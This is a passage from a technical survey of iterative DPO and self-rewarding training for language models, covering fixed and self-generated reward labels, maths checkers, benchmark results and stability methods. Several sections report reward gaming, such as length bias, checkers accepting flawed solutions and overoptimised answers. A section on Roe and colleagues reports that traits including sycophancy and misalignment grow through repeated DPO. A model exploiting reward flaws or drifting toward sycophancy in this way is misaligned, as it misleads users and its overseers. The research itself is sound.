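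The retrained log-ratio matched or beat the explicit reward with every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the result depends on what training makes the log-ratio represent, and that the log-ratio itself is not the problem. Their evidence supports this for finding mistakes in maths solutions. They did not test paraphrases, where Razin and colleagues found the largest failures. Gao and colleagues' method also needs a way to check whether the final answer is correct, which most chat data lacks.

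## Labelling every round with a fixed external reward

In iterative DPO, the labeller is usually an explicit reward model that developers train once and then keep fixed. The policy writes new answers every round, so its training pairs always contain the kind of answer it currently gives. The labeller therefore has a chance to reject bad answers that an earlier round accidentally made common.

Fresh samples don't improve the labeller, which was trained on older answers, and the policy can move very far from those. *RLHF Workflow* cites a measurement from Bai and colleagues' training run, in which answers became on average more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely under the trained policy as under the original one. If the labeller overrates such an answer, sampling it makes matters worse, because the policy then trains on a wrongly labelled pair.

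A frozen reward model can still improve the policy, even if both learned from the same comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* conjectures that reward models usually generalise better than policies. If so, the reward model can extend the old comparisons to new prompts and answers more accurately than DPO does, and the policy can learn from the resulting labels.

### The recipe in *RLHF Workflow*

The recipe from May 2024 used only public data and ran for three rounds.

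1. The team trained Llama 3 8B on public instruction data. The result was the initial policy and stayed the reference model throughout.
2. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a mixture of public preference datasets, then froze it.
3. In each round, the latest policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, half of them at a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied.
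4. The reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The team dropped pairs in which the two were identical.
5. The policy trained on the pairs with DPO, using $\beta = 0.1$. It continued from its latest weights, which took half as long as restarting and did not noticeably hurt the results.
6. A validation set decided which round's policy to keep.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's own. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. That rate was 10.2% for the initial policy, 22.5% for a version trained with offline DPO, and 31.3% for the iterative version. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the offline and iterative versions scored within about a point and a half of each other, so the extra rounds mainly improved how the policy converses. Another run reached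 44.8% on AlpacaEval, but its scores on the academic tests dropped significantly. The team chose the published model by reading its answers to randomly chosen prompts.

They also repeated the three rounds with other labellers. Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark that uses a model as judge, but it does not correct for length.

| Labeller | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
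| The team's reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| The same, with a penalty for length | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B, an older reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

Three rounds with UltraRM ended below the 22.5% that offline DPO had achieved, so fresh samples did not make up for a worse labeller. UltraRM favours long answers more strongly, with an average correlation of 0.19 between score and length, against 0.06 for the team's reward model. The policy trained on its labels also reached a lower training loss, which shows only that the labels were easier to fit.

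Even the weaker bias had a large effect. Penalising length shortened answers by 42% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost 7 points. According to *RLHF Workflow*, iteration amplifies length bias. This can happen even with a fixed reference, because one round rarely reaches the exact solution. The team did not publish answer lengths for each round, so readers cannot see how fast the bias grew.

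### One policy, two labellers

Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of a similar procedure on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B to see how much the labeller's generalisation matters. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on UltraFeedback. Further training used the prompts from *RLHF Workflow*, so both the prompts and the policy's answers differed from those in UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

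| Labeller | Original model | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit labeller added 3.47 points in the first round, although it had learned from the same comparisons as the DPO model. This supports the conjecture that a separate reward model can learn more from old preferences. The implicit labeller, which ranks answers less well when their wording is new, added only 0.93.

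The gap between the two policies was 2.54 points after the first round and 2.73 after the second. If the implicit reward's extra errors had compounded, the gap should have widened much more. Instead, both policies almost stopped improving, one at a lower level. Two rounds are too few to rule out compounding later, and a change of 0.19 points is too small to distinguish from noise on this benchmark. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points for their AlpacaEval results, though with stronger policies.

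### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh samples better than earlier comparisons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the original model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the answering model was updated after every training step. They call the settings in between semi-online, and ordinary iterative DPO is a semi-online setting with long gaps between updates.

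For maths, a program labelled each response by comparing its final answer with a reference solution. For chat, the labeller was Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model that stayed fixed. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each answer by how far its score exceeds the average of several answers to the same prompt.

| Training | Maths (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
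|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | not run | not run |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, update every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh samples helped on both tasks. On maths, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, but on chat it was too unstable. Most of the benefit of online training therefore seems to come from avoiding very old samples, which is encouraging for methods that work in rounds.

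The chat results also show how a fixed reward model can mislead. Athene-RM-8B favours long answers, and the policy's answers generally grew longer during semi-online and online training. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each policy to keep.

The online policy trained only on chat also got worse at maths, falling from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500. A policy trained first on maths and then on chat fell from 58.7% to 33.3%. Training on both at once, with the checker for maths and the reward model for chat, gave 57.3% on Math500 and slightly better chat scores than training on chat alone. The chat labels did little to reward correct maths. However, chat training included no maths dataset, so these runs don't show how much of the decline came from the reward model's errors and how much from ordinary forgetting.

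More recent work also supports using fresh samples. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO, but describes it as expensive because every round needs new answers and labels. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in 186,000 chatbot exchanges and used it to compare offline and online DPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used 20,000 prompts and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

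| Training | Labeller | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO | WildReward | 58.6 |
| Online DPO | ArmoRM | 60.4 |
| Online DPO | WildReward | 62.6 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of fresh samples. Offline DPO used the best and worst of four answers to each prompt, while online DPO used the best and worst of eight, which tends to give pairs with a larger difference in quality.

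The choice between the two labellers accounted for about half of the online gain. ArmoRM produced the weaker policy, even though it scored 90.4% on RewardBench against 86.0% for the larger of WildReward's two versions. WildReward scored 69.7% to ArmoRM's 55.8% on a test of whether a reward model can ignore style and length. This ability may matter more in repeated training, where the policy has many chances to learn a superficial preference.

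### Rewards that check the answer

A program that compares a final answer with a known solution applies the same rule to every policy's answers, however unusual their wording, so it does not need to generalise as a learned reward does. If errors in the labeller were the only limit on iterative DPO, training with such a checker should keep improving the policy for longer than training with a learned reward.

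Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In every round, Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They paired solutions that had the right final answer, as winners, with solutions that didn't, as losers, using up to ten pairs per problem. The reference was always the previous round's model, so the rewards added up over rounds, but this is far less dangerous when the rewards are correct.

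Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. A single round with twice as many pairs, run to check whether the gain came simply from more data, reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. Updating the model that writes the solutions therefore mattered more than the number of pairs.

Their loss combined DPO with a second term that directly raises the probability of the winning solutions. Without that term, the first round reached only 61.8%, and plain DPO had made the winning solutions less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from the term in their maths runs, where the probability of the winning solutions did not fall much. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the term helps when the initial model substantially underfits its training data, but that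 it lowered performance in the paper's own iterative runs.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* whether the method could match reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 competition problems, using a checker to label the responses. The model's average score over five maths tests rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two models trained by reinforcement learning, from the same base model and on the same problems, scored 47.7 and 48.8. Another iterative DPO model, trained on about 200,000 problems, scored 47.0.

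These differences are too small to rank the methods. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so solving one more of them raises the average by 0.7 points. The clearer advantage was in compute. The six rounds took about a day on four GPUs, while one of the reinforcement learning runs used 32 GPUs for a day and a half.

In both studies, progress slowed after about three rounds, even with the checker. Pang and colleagues suspect that the fixed set of problems limited further gains. A problem also stops producing preference pairs once the policy gets every attempt right. Both teams raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more varied solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues measured a large fall in the variety of the policy's next-token choices during semi-online and online maths training, and could not reliably prevent it.

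A reliable labeller also cannot give the policy a skill it lacks. In a single round of DPO with checked answers, Tu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on four maths tests from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%.

### Wrong solutions that pass the checker

Using the checker still means assuming that a whole solution is right if its final answer is right. When the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, training rewards that reasoning too.

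Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that such *false positives* become more common when developers sample more solutions to each problem. Suppose each attempt is truly correct with probability $c$, and a wrong attempt passes the checker with probability $f$. Among the solutions that pass, the share of false positives is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,f}{c + (1-c)\,f}$$

For any given problem, this share does not depend on the number of samples, but drawing more samples changes which problems enter the training data. A preference pair needs one solution that passes and one that fails, so a problem the policy almost never solves produces no pair from two samples but may produce one from sixteen. These added problems have a low $c$, and lucky wrong solutions make up a larger share of their few passes.

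The effect can be large even with a fairly strict checker. If 5% of wrong attempts pass, the false-positive share is about 5% for a problem with an overall pass rate of one in two, 37% at one in eight, and 79% at one in sixteen. This assumes that wrong attempts are equally likely to pass on every problem. Rao and colleagues also proved that when $c$ is unknown and all its values are equally likely beforehand, the expected share rises with the number of attempts before the first pass.

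The team then checked real solutions. Qwen3 8B wrote up to eight per problem, and the team grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three people with doctorates in mathematics examined 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two language models judged larger samples.

| Attempts needed | False positives, human judges | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
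|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The figures rise in all three columns, and the human judges' increase from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The percentages themselves are much less certain, because each solution had only one human judge and the language models found far fewer false positives. Still, if the human figures are roughly right, more than a quarter of the accepted solutions were flawed even in the easiest group.

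The evidence that these flaws harm the policy is weaker. Rao and colleagues trained three models for four rounds with different numbers of samples per problem. The table gives the models' average scores on five maths tests.

| Model | Before training | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
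| Qwen3 8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

Only Llama did worse with more samples. With 16 samples, it reached 21.5 after the first round and fell to 20.7 by the fourth. Rao and colleagues attribute the decline to an increase in false positives during training, but did not measure how their number changed between rounds. Qwen3 4B did best with 16 samples.

More samples also produced more pairs (for Llama, 16,241 with 16 samples and 5,246 with two), so the amount of training differed. When Rao and colleagues limited every Llama run to 5,000 pairs, the scores were 21.3, 21.3, 21.4 and 21.4. They present this test as support for their argument, but it shows no harm from sampling more.

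Their second argument applies even to a perfect checker. If the policy used to solve a problem once in $N$ attempts, making it solve that problem reliably requires a KL divergence on the problem roughly proportional to $\log N$. Raising the success rate to 50% takes a divergence of at least 0.73 if the policy started at one in sixteen, and none if it started at one in two. Llama's measured divergence on Math500 problems was indeed 2.3 times as large with 16 samples as with two. That comparison has the same weakness, because the 16-sample run trained on three times as many pairs, which would also move the policy further.

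To test the effect of wrong reference answers, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers with "0", so the checker rewarded any solution to those problems that ended in zero. The 16-sample search found a solution matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two samples. This confirms that a wider search finds more of a labeller's mistakes. But the 16-sample policy scored 19.5, 20.3, 20.8 and 19.1 over the four rounds, while the two-sample policy fell from 20.0 to 12.7. The team thinks the two-sample policy had too few useful pairs. The benefit of the extra correct solutions seems to have outweighed the harm from the extra false ones.

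*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* also found that moderately wide sampling helped. After three rounds, a Gemma 7B model scored 49.2% on the MATH benchmark with six samples per problem and 51.2% with twelve. Using thirty samples neither improved nor lowered the score further.

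## Labelling every round with the model's own reward

When the policy labels its own answers, the labeller may improve along with the policy, unlike a frozen reward model. But a wrong label does more lasting damage, because training on it also changes the model that labels the next round.

### The model as a written judge

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations with ranked answers. They used about 3,200 examples to teach the model to answer requests and another 1,630 to teach it to grade answers by writing a short justification and then a score out of five. An earlier fine-tuned model had written these gradings, and the team kept only those whose scores matched the human rankings of the answers. Human judgement therefore shaped the labeller at the start, but people did no labelling after that.

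Each round of DPO then ran as follows.

1. A fixed model, Llama 2 70B Chat, wrote new prompts.
2. The latest policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy graded each answer three times, using five criteria such as relevance and clarity, and the team averaged the grades.
4. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, unless their grades were equal.
5. The policy trained on the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$.

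The first of the paper's three iterations is the supervised model, so only the other two are rounds of DPO. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and are not corrected for length.

| Measure | Supervised model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
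| Answers given full marks that people also ranked first (%) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| School maths, GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The win rate rose by about five points in each round, but the answers also became more than twice as long, which tends to raise this win rate on its own. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. That makes a real improvement likely, but people may favour long answers too.

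The model became a slightly better judge, which matters most for later rounds. Human-checked gradings had raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7% before the first round, and two rounds of self-labelling added 3 points. The test used held-out Open Assistant answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate on the policy's own new answers. The answers that the judge gave full marks, which matter most for choosing winners, were people's first choices less often after the second round than after the first.

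Yuan and colleagues found little or no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expected the gains to level off eventually. How well a model grades in writing also depends heavily on its instructions. Before any training in grading, the model ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly with their grading prompt and only 26.6% with another published prompt.

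*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a longer run of the same method on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with length control. Over four rounds, the model's score for the first turn of a conversation rose from 8.32 to 8.38 out of ten, while its second-turn score fell from 7.91 to 7.68. Its agreement score as a judge rose from 62.8% to 64.1% after two rounds, then fell to 60.2% after the third and was 61.5% after the fourth. These changes are small, but they give no sign that the judge keeps improving. The paper's remedy is to have the model also compare its own judgements and train on the better ones.

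Whole-number grades also waste data, because good answers often get the same grade. In a replication in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B wrote four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, but its grades produced only about 3,000 pairs per round. In mathematics, it may help to have the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that with this method, the model's maths and its judging both improved from the first model to the fourth.

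### The implicit reward as a scorer

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the policy's implicit reward instead of a written judge, a method they call DICE. They started from two public models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. In each round, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from the policy, paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward, and trained the policy on about 9,600 of these pairs.

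In round $t$, DICE scores an answer by comparing the latest policy with the one before it:

$$\hat r_t(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

In the first round, $\pi_{t-1}$ is the DPO-trained model and $\pi_{t-2}$ is the supervised model it was trained from, so the score reflects UltraFeedback's labels. In the second round, the score reflects only what the first round changed. The latest policy also becomes the reference model for the next round of DPO. If the updates were exact, each round would repeat the previous round's change.

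Under the uncorrected implicit reward, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this to annotators who prefer long answers, but they measured nearly the same average length for winners and losers in UltraFeedback. Another likely cause is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small positive log-ratio per token gives a long answer a high total.

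DICE therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the reward, and sets its strength so that preferred and rejected answers are about equally long. This reduced the average length difference to −21 characters. In the first round with Zephyr, using only self-labelled pairs, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

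The second addition, replay, mixes pairs from the original UltraFeedback data into every round, because the implicit reward makes mistakes and training on it alone can erase what the model learned from outside labels. The best share of original pairs was 50% for Zephyr and 10% for Llama 3. Without replay, Zephyr's best result over two rounds was 18.9%, reached in the first round. With half the pairs from UltraFeedback, it reached 20.7% in the second. At least for Zephyr, the gain in the second round therefore depended on outside labels, though these were old.

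The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The written judge used the same starting models with a grading prompt, but without the training in grading that Yuan and colleagues gave theirs.

| Model | Labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | Written judge | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
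| Zephyr 7B | Original pairs only | 12.7 | 13.4 | 5.0 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Written judge | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original pairs only | 18.2 | 20.2 | 21.0 | not run |

DICE made most of its gains in the first round, gained a little more in the second, and lost almost 7 points in the third with both models. Win rates without the length correction also fell, so longer answers alone don't explain the loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed. Label errors aren't the only possible cause, since in the runs on original pairs Zephyr lost more than 8 points in its second round, with labels from GPT-4. Separating the two causes would take a third round with the same prompts and an outside labeller, which they did not run.

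They also report that the implicit reward was more accurate on the policy's own answers than an explicit reward model trained on the same data. On 500 pairs from the first round, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, and the explicit model 62.4%. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found explicit rewards more accurate on new answers. But the 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set, in which each pair consists of the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward scored highest and lowest. The test therefore used the pairs with the largest gap in that reward, rather than those with the largest gap in the explicit reward. A random sample of answer pairs would have been fairer.

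### Using the implicit reward to select pairs

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward more cautiously. It selects preference pairs by their margin, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. After an ordinary first round of DPO, it keeps the 70% of original pairs with the largest margins. This removes many mislabelled pairs, because their margins tend to be small or negative. The policy also writes new answers, and the method adds the self-labelled pairs with the largest margins.

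The reference model for training is the previous round's policy. For scoring, the third round uses a weighted average of the last two changes:

$$0.7\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + 0.3\,\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The average is meant to limit any bias from a single round. It also keeps some direct influence from the first round, which used only outside labels. DICE's score, by contrast, would by then depend only on the latest change.

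The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval's prompts after three rounds, as judged by Claude 3. The iterative DPO baseline updated its reference model but did not label its own answers. In the last column, the policy trained on more than twice as many pairs in total, most of them self-labelled.

| Model | One round of DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA | SeRA with more self-labelled pairs |
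|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.5 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 27.3 |

Selection accounts for part of the improvement. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, TinyLlama's win rate was 63.0% with iterative DPO, 65.4% with selection alone, and 66.1% with both selection and self-labelled pairs. On Reddit summaries, it was 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%. When an outside reward model labelled new answers in every round, the win rate was only 64.6% on the Anthropic data and 59.5% on Reddit summaries, so the policy's own labels were at least as useful in these tests.

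Selecting pairs by margin also made the implicit reward less dependent on length. Among four ways of choosing TinyLlama's training pairs, it produced the reward that correlated most with GPT-4's scores and least with the length of the preferred answers. Ko and colleagues beat their baselines without DICE's length penalty.

As with DICE, combining self-labelled pairs with original ones worked better than using either alone. Adding self-labelled pairs helped until there were twice as many as original pairs, but performance dropped slightly at three times as many. Ko and colleagues think this drop may reflect the model's biases or a lack of variety in its answers. Only two of their three rounds used self-labelling, so their results don't show whether SeRA would avoid the decline that DICE had in its third self-labelled round.

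### A theory of growing confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers the first proofs about a self-labelling loop, for the case where the reward is the current policy's log-probability. The analysis centres on the *policy condition number*,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*$ is the policy's own most likely answer. If the policy gives its favourite answer a probability of one half on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 2. Long answers make it much larger. With 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0027%, and $\kappa_t$ is about 38,000.

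The first theorem limits what a single round can do. For some difficult problems, any self-rewarding method that uses $n$ samples leaves the policy with a probability of at most one half for its favourite answer on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. If the starting model's condition number is a hundred times larger, keeping this limit the same takes a hundred times as many samples.

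The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no larger than about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each round divides it by about 3.3. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

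That conclusion is too strong, because $c$ also includes the starting model. No prompt can have a starting confidence below $c$, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the remaining one, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model has very low confidence, $c$ is small and the bound stays large however many rounds follow. In the example with 100 tokens, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 1.9 even with 10,000 samples, which is too large to guarantee much.

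More basically, the theorem guarantees only confidence and not correctness, because the paper defines the optimal answer $y_t^*$ as the one that the policy itself finds most likely. The exact update derived earlier raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$, which fits the paper's loss function. Its stated objective puts $1/\beta$ in front of the KL penalty, which gives $1+\beta$ instead. After $T$ rounds, the total power is

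$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^T \quad\text{or}\quad (1+\beta)^T$$

Either way, the ranking of the answers never changes, and the policy converges on the answer the first model favoured. Suppose the first model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds raise the probabilities to the eighth power, so the wrong answer's share grows to 96%, which still meets the theorem's criterion for success.

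The same process can also improve accuracy. If the most likely answer is correct on 70% of prompts but a random sample is correct on only 55%, exact updates raise the accuracy of samples towards 70% but not beyond it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites 2025 work by Du and colleagues in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks, which suggests that the model's most likely answers are often good on such tasks.

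The proofs do not apply directly to written judges or to DICE, whose rewards are different. The paper lists Yuan and colleagues' study among those that found large early gains and then a plateau, as the theory predicts. But their model's win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round of DPO and 5.1 in the second, so two rounds were too few to show a plateau.

### When the newest model always wins

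Roe and colleagues studied how repeated training affects traits unrelated to quality. They trained models to show one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA, or a general misalignment seen in harmful advice. Each model then generated the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100 on twelve test questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the model first given the trait.

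With ordinary fine-tuning on the previous model's outputs, traits mostly persisted or faded. Amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials in which the models wrote free-form documents. With chat answers it was also rare and hard to reproduce. Only 1 of 170 repetitions of amplifying runs showed amplification when the first model was retrained with a new random seed.

DPO gave a different result when each round continued from the latest weights. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, which did not have the trait. In experiments with Qwen3 4B, mystical bliss and belief in luck grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. The results held over a wide range of settings, although the size of the effect depended on $\beta$ and the learning rate. Traits also grew when the rejected answers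 came from the model two rounds back.

When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The only exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the scores stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues also ran document training without restarting from the initial model, and found no significant amplification. In their experiments, reliable amplification required both continuing from the latest weights and using labels that contrasted the new model with an older one.

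These labels always favoured the latest model's answer, even if it was worse, so the experiment isolates the loop and does not test how well a model judges answers. A competent judge might reject an answer about lucky stars to a question about a job interview. The experiment also covers only small datasets and a few model families.

If the implicit reward were used to compare answers from an older and a newer model, it would often score the newer model's answers higher. With the older model as the reference, the newer model's answers have an average implicit reward of $\beta$ times a KL divergence, which is never negative, while the average for the older model's answers is never positive. DICE and SeRA avoid this automatic advantage by comparing answers from the same policy, but their scores can still favour whatever trait the last round strengthened.

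Amplification had side effects that a general quality score could miss. In the DPO runs, sentences became very short and repetitive, but the automatic judge still rated most answers coherent. The variety of next-token choices rose with the trait, then dropped in the runs that became incoherent. Roe and colleagues consider continued DPO the most worrying of their settings because a model can become more biased while still seeming to work.

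### Comparing a changing judge with a frozen one

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures the harm from the judge changing and the harm from wrong labels alone, which the preceding experiments do not. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions using its own verdicts on its answers, with GPT-5 as the outside standard. At the start, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of training with unaltered verdicts raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

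The team then flipped some of the correct verdicts. With 5% flipped, quality rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. With 15% flipped, which lowered the initial agreement to 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points. Correcting wrong verdicts raised quality to as much as 95.6%.

A comparison run used the same training but with a frozen judge. Both runs shared the first update, so any later difference came from the judge. The table shows how much further quality fell by the third round.

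| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Further fall with the changing judge | Further fall with the frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

At 72.1% agreement, the first update lowered quality by only about half a point, so almost all the damage came from the feedback between policy and judge. This is the most direct evidence here that self-labelling can compound errors, but it comes from one model and one task. Zhu and colleagues found that the agreement level at which training starts to do harm differs between models and tasks.

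### Making self-labelling more stable

One remedy is to trust a label less when two versions of the judge disagree. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, rank each set of answers twice, with the implicit rewards of the current and the previous round. From the agreement between the two rankings they calculate a consistency rate $C$, and train on

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

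With $C=1$ this is ordinary DPO, and the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. With a lower $C$, the loss is lowest at a finite lead of $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, so a doubtful label can't push the policy without limit. This lead is 2.2 for $C=0.9$, 0.85 for $C=0.7$, and zero for $C=0.5$, where the rankings give no reason to prefer either answer.

In experiments with Llama 3, plain self-rewarding got worse on several tests in its last round, while the version with the consistency rate kept improving. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to less accumulated bias. But two successive versions of a model share most of their weights and training, so they can agree on the same mistake. Checking their agreement can therefore reveal unstable labels but not a shared preference for, say, long answers. Zhu and colleagues found that *CREAM* also collapsed when they concentrated training on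 prompts where the model's own labels were least reliable.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* instead trains a model's written judgements and its implicit reward to agree. These two scores are computed differently, so their errors may vary more than those of two successive versions of the same score. But both come from one model, and their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

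Zhu and colleagues try to keep the judge stable as the policy learns. They use a small set of test questions to find the directions in weight space that most affect the model's judgements, then remove most of the change along those directions from each update. In their tests, this made training more robust to unreliable judgements and kept the gains from self-rewarding under normal conditions. The method also makes the judge more like a frozen one, so it has less chance to improve along with the policy.

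## Retraining the reward model between rounds

A frozen reward model can't learn from the policy's new answers, and a policy that labels its own answers gets no outside correction. Retraining a separate reward model on fresh outside labels avoids both problems. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week using labels from crowdworkers, and Wolf and colleagues describe it as a common remedy for overoptimisation. How well it works seems to depend on what developers do with the old labels and the old policy.

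### Why fresh labels should help

Optimisation makes overrated answers common and therefore easy to catch. In the earlier example, about two in 1,000 pairs from the original model contain the overrated bad answer. After one round with $\beta = 0.2$, the policy gives that answer 13% of the time, and about 225 in 1,000 new pairs compare it with a different answer. Retraining on these pairs gives the reward model over a hundred times as much evidence against it.

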